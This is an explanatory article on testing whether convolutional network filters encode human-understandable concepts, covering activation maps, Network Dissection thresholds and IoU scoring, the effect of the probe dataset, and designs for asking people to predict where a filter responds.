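# Testing with human judges whether convolutional network filters encode understandable concepts

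## What a convolutional filter is and what it means for it to encode a concept

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below, and the last layers turn the result into an answer, such as the kind of room a photograph shows. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until most answers are correct, and nobody decides in advance what any one filter should respond to. Yet researchers who inspect a trained network often report that one filter detects wheels, or that another detects striped cloth. One way to test such a report is to show people images on which the filter responded, ask them to predict its response to new images, and compare their predictions with the filter's actual output.

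### From a grid of weights to an activation map

A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights. Convolution is the operation of sliding that grid across an image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. Here is a 3 by 3 image with a bright patch at the upper right, and a 2 by 2 filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right:

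```
image        filter       output
1  1  6      -1  1        0  10
1  1  6      -1  1        0   5
1  1  1
```

At the top left all four pixels equal 1, and the sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. One step to the right it is −1 + 6 − 1 + 6 = 10. At the bottom right the bright patch fills only a quarter of the window, and the sum is −1 + 6 − 1 + 1 = 5. So this filter gives a high number at a vertical edge that runs from dark to bright, half as much for half an edge, and zero where brightness is uniform. An edge from bright to dark would give −10. Most networks replace negative sums with zero. Zeiler and Fergus write this step as max(x, 0) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

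The output grid is the filter's activation map for that image. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so all the numbers in the map measure the same pattern in different places, and it is natural to treat the map as a single thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, describe counting each output channel of a layer as one unit as common practice. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces one channel, which is called a "unit" when someone tries to interpret it.

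A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. A filter that reads it has a separate grid of weights for each channel, and the network adds the three results position by position. Deeper in the network, a filter ordinarily reads all the maps of the layer below and merges them into one new map, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A filter in the fifth layer therefore does not read pixels directly, but combines maps that are themselves combinations of earlier maps. People can often tell what a first-layer filter does by looking at its weights, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the first convolutional layers out of their experiments for that reason. In later layers the weights are unreadable, and the only practical way to find out what a filter does is to run images through the network and observe its response.

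### Coarse maps and wide receptive fields

The 3 by 3 image gave a 2 by 2 output because a filter two pixels wide fits into only two positions along each side (the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same sizes). The general rule, which Dumoulin and Visin derive, is that an input i pixels wide gives a map

⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

cells wide. Here k is the width of the filter, p is the number of zeros added at each edge, s is the stride, meaning how many pixels the filter moves at each step, and the brackets mean rounding down. A filter three pixels wide, with one zero at each edge and a stride of 2, turns 224 pixels into 112 cells.

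Networks repeat this halving with strides or with pooling, which keeps only the largest or the average value in each small window. The layer table in *Wider or Deeper* (2016) lists the usual sequence of sizes as 224, 112, 56, 28, 14, 7. In ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, the last convolutional stage has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells each, according to the table in *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018). Each filter in this stage therefore produces 49 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels. Each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the filter's map is too coarse to trace the outline of whatever the filter responds to.

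A cell's value can also depend on a larger region of the input image than the patch at its position in the grid. This region is called the cell's receptive field. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculate its width by adding to 1, for each layer, (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where k is the layer's filter width. For two layers of 3-wide filters, the first with a stride of 2, the width is 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels. For ResNet-50 they calculate 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so in principle every cell in the last stage can depend on the entire image.

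In practice, pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence a cell most, because they have more paths through the network to it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the effective field by covering small patches of an image one at a time, making about 5,000 covered copies per image, and recording how much each covered patch changed a unit's response. In the last pooled layer of their scene network, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide and the measured one averaged 72. A bright cell is therefore decent evidence of where the pattern lies, though something farther away may have contributed.

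### Top-activating images and the first "detectors"

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the network and sort them by how strongly the unit responds. The images with the strongest responses are its top-activating images. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine for a random selection of filters in each layer, along with reconstructions of the structure that had driven the response. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. The top patches for one fifth-layer filter seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions indicated that it was responding to the grass in the background. Someone judging by the foreground objects would have named the filter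 wrongly or given up on naming it.

The word "detector" became common with the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues. They trained a network to classify 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, without labels for the objects in them. Then they showed paid online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit, cut down to the active regions. The workers described a common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. In every layer, about 60 percent of units had a theme that fitted more than 75 percent of their images. Many of the themes in the later layers were objects, so the network seemed to have learned to detect things like beds and lamps from scene labels alone.

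A later example is harder to attribute to a generous interpretation of a few pictures. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of another scene network responded to airplanes. On labelled photographs the network had never seen, a simple cut-off on the unit's peak response distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

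However, coherent top images are weaker evidence than they seem. *Net2Vec* (2018) cites earlier work in which random mixtures of a layer's filters also produced coherent sets of image patches, so coherence is not unique to individual filters. The top images also show only a tiny, extreme sample of a filter's responses.

### Four claims in one sentence

"This filter encodes wheels" runs together several statements that can be true or false independently:

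1. The filter responds where there is a wheel.
2. It responds only where there is a wheel.
3. People can recognise the pattern it responds to, and can predict its response on new images.
4. The network uses the filter's response when it deals with wheels.

Recall is the share of a concept's instances that the filter responds to, and precision is the share of the filter's responses that fall on the concept. Suppose a set of photographs contains four wheels, and the filter responds in five places, three of which are wheels. Its recall is three out of four and its precision is three out of five. Both figures depend on how strong a response must be to count. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and never raises recall.

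*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a unit's strongest images can give a misleading picture of how it responds to a concept overall. The paper examined a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed monarch butterflies. (The unit is in one of the later layers that have no spatial map, so it is not a filter, but the same calculations apply to filters.) By the standard of the 2014 study, it is a monarch detector with a precision of 0.98. However, the dataset held 1,241 monarchs, so recall for those 60 images is about 5 percent, which is low partly because so few images were counted. Two other results matter more. The unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of the monarchs, and at the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else,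 more than 99 percent of the images above it showed something else.

The 99 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because monarchs made up fewer than two in a thousand of the 721,536 images. A unit that responded to 90 percent of the monarchs and only 10 percent of the other images would pick out about 1,100 monarchs and 72,000 other images, a precision of 1.5 percent. Precision depends on how common the concept is in the probe dataset, so it can be very low even for a unit that carries real information about the concept. Gale and colleagues accept that the monarch unit responds to something more frequent in monarch images than in others, but they object to calling it a detector. They concede that where to draw that line is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit should catch more members of the category than it misses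 and produce more hits than false alarms.

Tests of human prediction provide evidence about the first three statements at once. A person infers the pattern from some examples and uses it to predict the filter's response to other images. If a prediction is wrong, either the person has the wrong concept, or the filter misses part of the concept or responds to things outside it. Zimmermann and colleagues measure how interpretable a unit is by how well people can predict its response.

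A test that uses only a filter's top-activating images can barely measure recall, because wheels that the filter ignored, for example, will rarely appear in those images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a small study that also used random images. Participants worked out a concept from five top-activating images, then rated 16 patches in each of ten images, five top-activating and five random, as low, medium or high. The study tested features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features, but the task would also work for a filter. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete two features.

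Accurately predicting a filter's response does not show whether the network uses the filter. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active together with the concept and if removing or altering it changes how the concept affects the network's predictions. A filter's response and the network's prediction can depend on different parts of an image. In one photograph of a car that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the strongest filter in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. A person could have predicted that filter's response perfectly and learned little about why the network gave its answer.

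To test whether a network uses particular units, Bau and colleagues forced them to output zero, without retraining, and measured how much accuracy fell. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the 512 units lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy over all scene types barely changed. Bau and colleagues concluded that the match between units and objects is not spurious. Freiesleben is unconvinced by this line of work. He cites an earlier study from the same group, in which removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8 percent on average, and takes the small effect as evidence against the claim that units represent concepts.

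The ski-resort figures are much larger than that, and they show that the network depends on these units. They don't show that it relies on the snow unit to detect snow. Bau and colleagues selected and scored the units by their effect on how well the network recognized ski resorts, so a unit that responded to snow and to some other useful cue would also have passed.

### Extension and meaning

Even a filter that detected a concept with perfect precision and recall might capture only the concept's extension, the collection of things it covers, and not its meaning. This philosophical distinction goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, and Räz (2023) applies it to neural networks in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. The extension of "cat" is all cats, while its meaning includes what follows from being a cat, such as being an animal and usually having four legs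 and fur.

Comparing a filter's activations with a concept means comparing the image regions where the filter activates with the regions that contain the concept. If the two sets of regions coincide, the filter and the concept have the same extension within the probe dataset, but any other concept that covers the same regions would score equally well. Freiesleben gives the example, for a related method, of a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A response to basketballs cannot be distinguished from a response to orange using that dataset. Räz describes an ambiguity that is harder to remove, in which people see a plane but the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

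New images can help show whether a filter responds to basketballs or to round orange objects. A tangerine and a black-and-white basketball would separate these two readings, and a good human test includes such cases. Räz suggests using synthetic images for this, together with a combination of several methods, but expects them to solve the problem only to some extent. Each new image can rule out some rival readings, but others will fit every image tried so far. For example, it is hard to tell whether a filter detects planes or shiny barred tubes, because shiny barred tubes are nearly always planes.

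### Why the judges have to be people

Asking people is slow, and computers can do part of the work. Network Dissection, the best-known automatic method, compares each unit's responses with image regions already labeled from a fixed list of concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used a list of 1,197 concepts and acknowledged its main limit, which is that a unit matching an understandable concept missing from the list will score poorly. The method returns its highest-scoring label even when the right one is not on the list. Räz connects this limit to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation in a limited set may simply be the best of a bad lot.

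Human raters sometimes disagree with the automatic method, which takes its labels from a list. For one unit, the raters wrote "windows" where the method assigned "chequered". For another, they wrote "horizontal lines" where it assigned "crosswalk". Neither answer is plainly wrong, and only new images, such as a chequered tablecloth or a window without panes, could show which describes the unit better. The 2014 study let its workers write freely so that a dictionary would not restrict what they could find.

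Even when judges can name a concept freely, they still need a name for it. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. That standard is sensible for most purposes but a little too strict for vision, because people can recognise a particular kind of curve or sheen in different pictures without having a word for it. A prediction test can detect that ability, because judges can mark a place on an image without naming anything. It also offers some protection against judges' readiness to see familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures, a weakness Freiesleben stresses, because someone who has imagined a pattern will tend to predict badly.

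Human judges cannot establish that a filter encodes nothing. Freiesleben cites research in which networks learned features that reliably predict the right answer but that people do not use, and he gives the typical texture of a sweater as an example. Every judge might fail to identify what a filter tuned to such a texture encodes, even if the network relied heavily on that filter.

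## Turning a filter's activations into a binary mask

A person who predicts where a filter will respond marks a region of an image, while the filter produces a grid of numbers. To compare the two, researchers turn the grid into a region by keeping only the positions where the number is above a chosen threshold. The result is a binary mask, which records whether the filter responds at each position.

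Suppose a filter gives this activation map for a photograph of a wheel:

```
0  0  1  0
0  6  8  1
0  5  9  2
0  0  2  0
```

A threshold of 7 keeps two cells, the 8 and the 9. A threshold of 4.5, half the map's maximum, keeps the four cells in the middle. A threshold of zero keeps eight cells, or half the image.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a mask fits a labelled region. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If the wheel fills the four middle cells, the four-cell mask scores 4/4 = 1. The two-cell mask scores 2/4 = 0.5 because it misses half the wheel. The eight-cell mask also scores 4/8 = 0.5, because half of it lies outside the wheel.

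### Network Dissection step by step

Bau, Zhou and colleagues set out the best-known procedure for choosing a threshold and scoring the mask in *Network Dissection* (2017). The procedure needs a probe dataset with concepts already marked, so they assembled one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled") from five existing collections. Broden has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, which are objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels cover only the pixels that show the concept, but scene and texture labels cover entire images. The number of images per concept varies widely, averaging 59,250 per colour, 491 per object and 38 per scene.

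The procedure for a single unit is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Pool the numbers from all positions in all the maps, and find the threshold T that only 0.5 percent of them exceed: P(a > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the surrounding cells.
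4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. These form the mask M.
5. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L, adding up the areas over the dataset before dividing: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
6. Give the unit the name of the highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Enlarging the map before cutting it makes a large difference to the mask. With a threshold of 7, cutting the wheel map first would leave two whole cells. If the map is enlarged first, the values fall gradually from 8 to 6 on the left, crossing 7 halfway, and from 8 to 1 on the right, crossing 7 after only a seventh of the distance. The final mask covers about 0.9 of a cell. Its smooth outline looks more precise than the map is, since interpolation adds no information about what the filter responded to between the cell centres. In the extended version of the 2017 paper,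 Zhou and colleagues add that a unit may not be centred in its receptive field, which can shift the mask by a few pixels.

Adding up areas across images before dividing also affects the score. For example, the concept might fill 10 pixels in one photograph, where the mask covers exactly those pixels, and 90 pixels in another, where the mask is empty. The average of the two separate scores is 0.5, but the pooled score is 10/100 = 0.1. Large instances that the unit misses therefore lower the score a lot. Mask pixels in images without the concept also lower it, although the sums leave out images that have no labels of the concept's category.

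### Why the cut-off is so low

Freiesleben calls the IoU cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that the 2017 paper does not explain it. He also points out that even the best units shown there reach only about 0.3, which he takes to mean that the concept and the unit's activations match only to 30 percent.

However, the size of the mask limits the IoU, which cannot exceed the smaller of the mask and concept areas divided by the larger. If a concept fills 5 percent of the pixels and the mask fills 0.5 percent, the IoU is at most 0.1, even if the whole mask lies on the concept. The table shows this limit for four concept sizes and the share of the mask that must lie on the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

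| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask needed on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

A cut-off of 0.04 is fairly demanding for a concept that fills 5 percent of the pixels. A mask the size of the unit's, placed at random, would put 5 percent of its area on the concept and score less than 0.005. For a concept that fills only 0.5 percent of the pixels, a unit can pass with 92 percent of its mask outside the concept. If a concept fills more than an eighth of the pixels, no unit can reach the cut-off. So Freiesleben is right that the cut-off needs a justification, but his reading of 0.3 as a 30 percent match is too harsh, because 0.3 may be close to the maximum score for a large concept.

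Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by saying that other values change how many units count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This is a good defence for comparing networks, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular filter detects wheels.

A unit can provide useful information about a concept even when its IoU is low. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, the airplane unit distinguished airplanes well from other objects, although its IoU with airplanes was only 0.09. But Gale and colleagues found poor hit rates and many false alarms among units that had passed the 0.04 rule.

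More recent figures suggest that a typical unit's responses are fairly precise but miss most of the concept. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) evaluated the 512 units in a late layer of ResNet18, a small relative of ResNet-50, as classifiers of their assigned concepts. Average precision was 0.69 and average recall was 0.20. To avoid choosing a single IoU cut-off, they also counted the units that pass at each cut-off and integrated that count from 0 to 1. The resulting score equals the sum of the units' IoUs, which was 34.61, or about 0.07 per unit.

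A detector's top image patches can look highly consistent even when its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than they suggest. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "head" detectors that they built from random combinations of units. IoU can also be misleading. A unit that responded only to the legs of wooden stools could be perfectly consistent and still score below 0.04, because its activations would be compared with entire chairs in Broden. A unit can also pass under a name that is too narrow. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, scored 0.144 for "airplane", although Bau and colleagues describe it as responding to white ellipsoids and jets.

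### How many units pass, and whether people agree

Most published counts give the number of different concepts a layer detects, so several units that detect the same concept count once. The table shows counts for two networks trained to recognise scenes. The VGG-16 counts come from the 2020 study and the ResNet18 counts from Doumanoglou and colleagues.

| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours | Scenes | Textures |
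|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, two layers before the last convolutional layer | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 | – | – |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 | – | – |
| ResNet18, late layer | 43 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 135 | 17 |

The results for the two networks are not directly comparable because, for VGG-16, Bau and colleagues kept the top 1 percent of activations instead of 0.5 percent and used a computer model instead of human annotators to mark the concepts. They used the same method for both VGG-16 layers, though, and the last layer matched nearly twice as many kinds of object as the earlier one. The 2017 study found a similar progression in AlexNet, from colours and textures in the first layers to objects and parts in the fifth.

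In the extended version, ResNet has the most detected concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. Zhou and colleagues warn that counting concepts may favour large networks, since more units give more chances to match a concept. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detected concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

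Freiesleben objects that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off. In ResNet18, however, 414 of the 512 units received a label, covering 204 concepts, but 269 of those units were matched to scenes. Scene labels cover the entire image, so these matches give little information about which part of a kitchen or a street drives the response.

Bau and colleagues also checked their labels with paid online workers, using the AlexNet trained on scenes. People had already described each unit in their own words after looking at its top image patches. Raters first decided whether those descriptions were valid, and units with valid descriptions counted as interpretable. Raters then saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection, and raters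 did not know which.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75 percent of the automatic labels for object units, compared with 90 percent of the human ones. For texture units, they accepted 39 percent of the automatic labels and 96 percent of the human ones, though there were only 23 such units. Raters accepted automatic labels slightly more often than human ones only for scenes.

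This is decent evidence that the labels for late layers are often reasonable, but the test was lenient. It left out units that people could not describe, so it could not show whether Network Dissection gives confident names to units with no clear theme. Raters also saw only the strongest responses, which provide little evidence about recall.

### Other places to cut

The 0.5 percent threshold suits a study that ranks concepts over a whole dataset, because every unit marks the same share of positions, however large its activations are. It is awkward for a test that asks people to predict a response on a single image. In a layer with 7 by 7 maps, a unit produces 2.94 million activations over 60,000 images, and only 14,700 of them exceed the threshold. Even if each of those were in a different image, three quarters of the images would have an empty mask.

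Keeping every cell above zero requires no choice of threshold, and the cells it drops pass nothing to the next layer anyway. But it treats the 1s at the edge of the wheel map the same as the 9. Weak responses like the 1s are common and often have little to do with the concept.

A threshold set at a share of the maximum adapts to each unit's scale. The maximum can be that of one map, as with the four-cell mask, or the highest value the unit reaches on any image. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), for example, counts a neuron as active only above 80 percent of its highest activation. The second version is weaker in one respect, because a single image sets the scale. If one unusual photograph produced a value of 30, half the maximum would be 15 and the wheel map would have no active cells, whereas a quantile would barely change.

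A quantile can also be computed for each image separately. Zhou and colleagues used the top 20% of a unit's activations within one image to show which regions had contributed to a prediction. On the wheel map, the top fifth is three cells, the 9, the 8 and the 6. The advantage is that every image gets a mask of about the same size, but an image gets one even if the filter hardly responded to it. A map whose highest value was 0.1 would also have three "active" cells, and a judge who correctly predicted no response would be marked wrong.

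Other studies have tuned the threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) chooses the share of activations that count as active separately for each scoring formula, by trying values on a small set of neurons and keeping the best. This makes the comparison between formulas fairer, but the mask then depends partly on the formula that will score it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a threshold to select whole images instead of pixels, keeping those whose activation is high relative to the neuron's median. Moving that threshold from 4 to 12 changed the results very little, with one of the main scores staying between 85.6 and 86.3 percent. The exact threshold probably matters less for selecting images than for drawing outlines, because the strongest images pass at any of these settings.

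Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025) do without a mask. They object that high quantiles throw away most of a unit's activation, so they take the average activation inside the concept's region instead. For the wheel in the four middle cells, that average is (6 + 8 + 5 + 9)/4 = 7. The average uses the strength of the response, which a mask discards, but it ignores everything outside the region. If every other cell in the map were also 7, the score for "wheel" would be the same, even though the filter would be useless for finding wheels.

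### What weaker activations respond to

A looser threshold enlarges the mask and can also change the label a unit receives. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of activations they kept in AlexNet's fifth layer from 0.25 to 4 percent. With larger shares, more units matched colours, textures and other general concepts. At the strict threshold, one unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at looser ones the best label for both was "brown". Shares smaller than 0.5 percent missed some objects.

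Mask size could explain part of this. In the wheel map, a two-cell mask best fits a hubcap, a four-cell mask the wheel, and an eight-cell mask the wheel and its surroundings. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that size cannot explain all of it. Colours and objects have similar average areas in their dataset, yet looser thresholds favoured colours and penalised objects. They conclude that a unit responds to different things at different levels of activation.

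To study this, they sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, made a separate mask for each range, and searched for the best description of each mask. A description could combine up to three concepts, as in "black or blue or grey". On the last layer of ResNet18, the average IoU was 0.27 for the lowest range and fell steadily to 0.09 for the highest.

These scores are poor evidence that a unit's weakest responses are its most understandable. The labels for the lowest range were mostly combinations of colours that repeated from unit to unit, and the same kinds of label appeared in untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues therefore treat them as default labels, the ones the search returns when activations are random. By this standard, 93 percent of the lowest ranges and 37 percent of the second-lowest were unspecialised, compared with 1 percent or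 less of the others. Comparing IoUs between masks of different sizes is misleading because a large mask that fits nothing in particular can easily outscore a small one that fits an object.

The middle ranges often matched general things such as buildings or sky, while the highest range matched more specific objects. The weaker activations tended to surround the stronger ones, as in the wheel map, where 1s and 2s lie along the edge of the central block. Some of that ring is to be expected in any coarse map, because neighbouring cells have overlapping receptive fields and interpolation creates intermediate values around every peak. The ring therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the filter responds to the surroundings.

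The network does use these weaker activations. Removing one range at a time changed between 9.7 and 13.8 percent of its predictions, and removing the highest range changed only slightly more than removing the middle ones. The ranges contain different numbers of activations, so this does not show that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one. But a mask of the top 0.5 percent does leave out activity that affects the network's predictions.

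### The same filter on different images

The probe dataset matters as much as the threshold. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet18, using two parts of Broden. One was ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 images, and the other was Pascal, with 10,103. They compared the 123 units that passed the cut-off on both. According to the full table in the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 69 of them received radically different labels (the main text gives the number as 60). Here are four of these units, with their IoUs:

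| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues reject the most obvious explanation, which is that these units are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated kinds of content) and each dataset reveals a different kind. They scored both labels on both datasets, and only 7 of the 69 units exceeded 0.04 for both concepts.

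That check is weaker than it looks, because some of the low scores probably come from differences in how the datasets name objects. "Bus" scores exactly zero on ADE20k for every unit in the comparison, including unit 257, but this may be because ADE20k appears to label buses as "autobus". Naming doesn't fully explain unit 257's lower score on ADE20k, though. Its best label there was "tent", at 0.042, so it scored no higher than that for "autobus", far below its 0.279 for buses on Pascal.

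The quantile threshold probably contributes to the difference, because it always selects 0.5 percent of positions. If a dataset has too few buses to fill that share, the positions selected for a unit that responds to buses will include weaker responses to other things, and the unit may be labeled with one of those. The two datasets differ in how often objects appear. Dogs, for example, are in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the images the network was trained on.

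Sometimes neither label may be right. A washing machine has a round door and a bicycle has round wheels, so unit 384 may respond to a circular rim. A person who saw top-activating images from both datasets might notice this immediately, but an automatic method could find it only if "rim" were on its list of concepts.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures how often neurons respond to images that do not show their assigned concept, and how this changes with the threshold. It tested 64 neurons in a dense layer, where each neuron gives one number per image instead of a spatial map, so the results apply to whole images, not masks. The images came from online searches for the concepts' names, and the thresholds were fractions of each neuron's highest recorded activation.

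| Neuron and label | Images with the concept, above zero | Images without it, above zero | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62, buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| 0, building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| 43, central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| 54, skyscraper | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

The last three columns are also for images without the concept. With a threshold of zero, neuron 43 responds to nearly every image that shows a central reservation, the strip that divides the two sides of a road, but also to 85 percent of the images that don't, which would make its label almost worthless. At 60 percent of the maximum activation, false responses nearly disappear. But the table gives the share of images with a central reservation that the neuron responds to only for the zero threshold,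 so it doesn't show how many the stricter threshold would miss.

The study then repeated the measurement on 1,050 ADE20k images, after paid workers had added missing labels. False responses were less frequent overall, which supports using the first set of figures as upper limits. But there were exceptions, including the buffet neuron. At 20 percent of the maximum, it responded to 25.8 percent of the ADE20k images without a buffet, about twice the 12.4 percent measured on the search results.

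## Asking people to mark where a filter will respond on a new image

Researchers can use masks to check whether someone understands a filter. The person studies some images with the masks visible, then gets a new image without a mask and marks the region where they expect the filter to respond. Someone who has worked out that a filter responds to wheels should mark only the wheels of a bus they have never seen.

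There seems to be no published experiment in which people draw where a convolutional filter will respond on a new image. The closest studies tested features of sparse autoencoders. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to click on a single point, and participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* rated the squares of a grid. Researchers have tried most parts of the drawing test in other experiments.

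*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes the general method: someone explains what a neuron responds to, a "simulator" (a program or a person) uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs, and the researcher compares the predictions with the real activations. In a drawing test, the same person works out what the filter responds to and predicts its response, without having to put the explanation into words.

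### Choosing the filters

Testing only the filters whose top images look clearest can make a layer seem more understandable than it is. *Net2Vec* warns that a focus on extreme responses can favour easy cases that do not represent a layer's average behaviour. If only 40 of a layer's 512 filters were obvious, judges tested on the 20 clearest would make nearly perfect predictions, but this would not show how well they could predict the 472 less obvious ones.

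A random sample avoids this. If people can predict 20 out of 50 randomly sampled filters, the best estimate for the layer is 40 percent, and the true figure is probably between about 26 and 54 percent. Some of the sampled filters may respond to almost nothing in the probe dataset, which leaves no examples to show. They should still count towards the total, because replacing them with more active ones would raise the estimate.

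Researchers can also sample filters by how much they contribute to the network's answers. This estimates how well people can predict the filters that most affect those answers, whereas random sampling estimates what share of a layer's filters people can predict. The results could differ a lot if the answers depend mostly on a few filters. Either method is defensible if the researcher settles on the sampling rule before looking at any filter's images.

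Researchers can also start from a person's concept and search for a matching unit. In *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022), a radiologist marks an important region of an image, and the system looks for neurons whose top 1 percent of activations overlap with it. This is useful for finding candidates, but overlap on one image is weak evidence that a neuron encodes the concept. If each of 512 neurons had a 2 percent chance of overlapping the region by accident, about ten would match without encoding the radiologist's concept. Each candidate still has to pass a prediction test on other images.

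### Showing people examples

The example images need to show where the filter responded, because people can't tell from an unmarked photograph of a car whether the filter responded to the wheel, the windscreen or the road. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) describes a good display for filters in AlexNet's fifth layer. Annotators saw the ten images of one kind of object, such as cars, that activated a filter most. A dark shade covered each image and became more transparent where the activation was higher, and a green square marked the maximum. The annotators decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten images. Two annotators gave matching answers about the type of filter 79 percent of the time.

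Graded shading shows how strongly a filter responded, but a drawing test scores people against a sharp-edged mask. The example images should therefore also show masks, made with the same threshold used for scoring. Otherwise people cannot learn whether the filter's region usually covers the hubcap, the whole wheel, or the wheel and some of the road.

Annotators should see several examples at once. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that annotators may be unable to label an activation map without first comparing several images. For example, a highlighted patch on one bicycle could mean a wheel, spokes or thin metal. A second image with a highlighted car wheel makes "spokes" and "thin metal" less likely.

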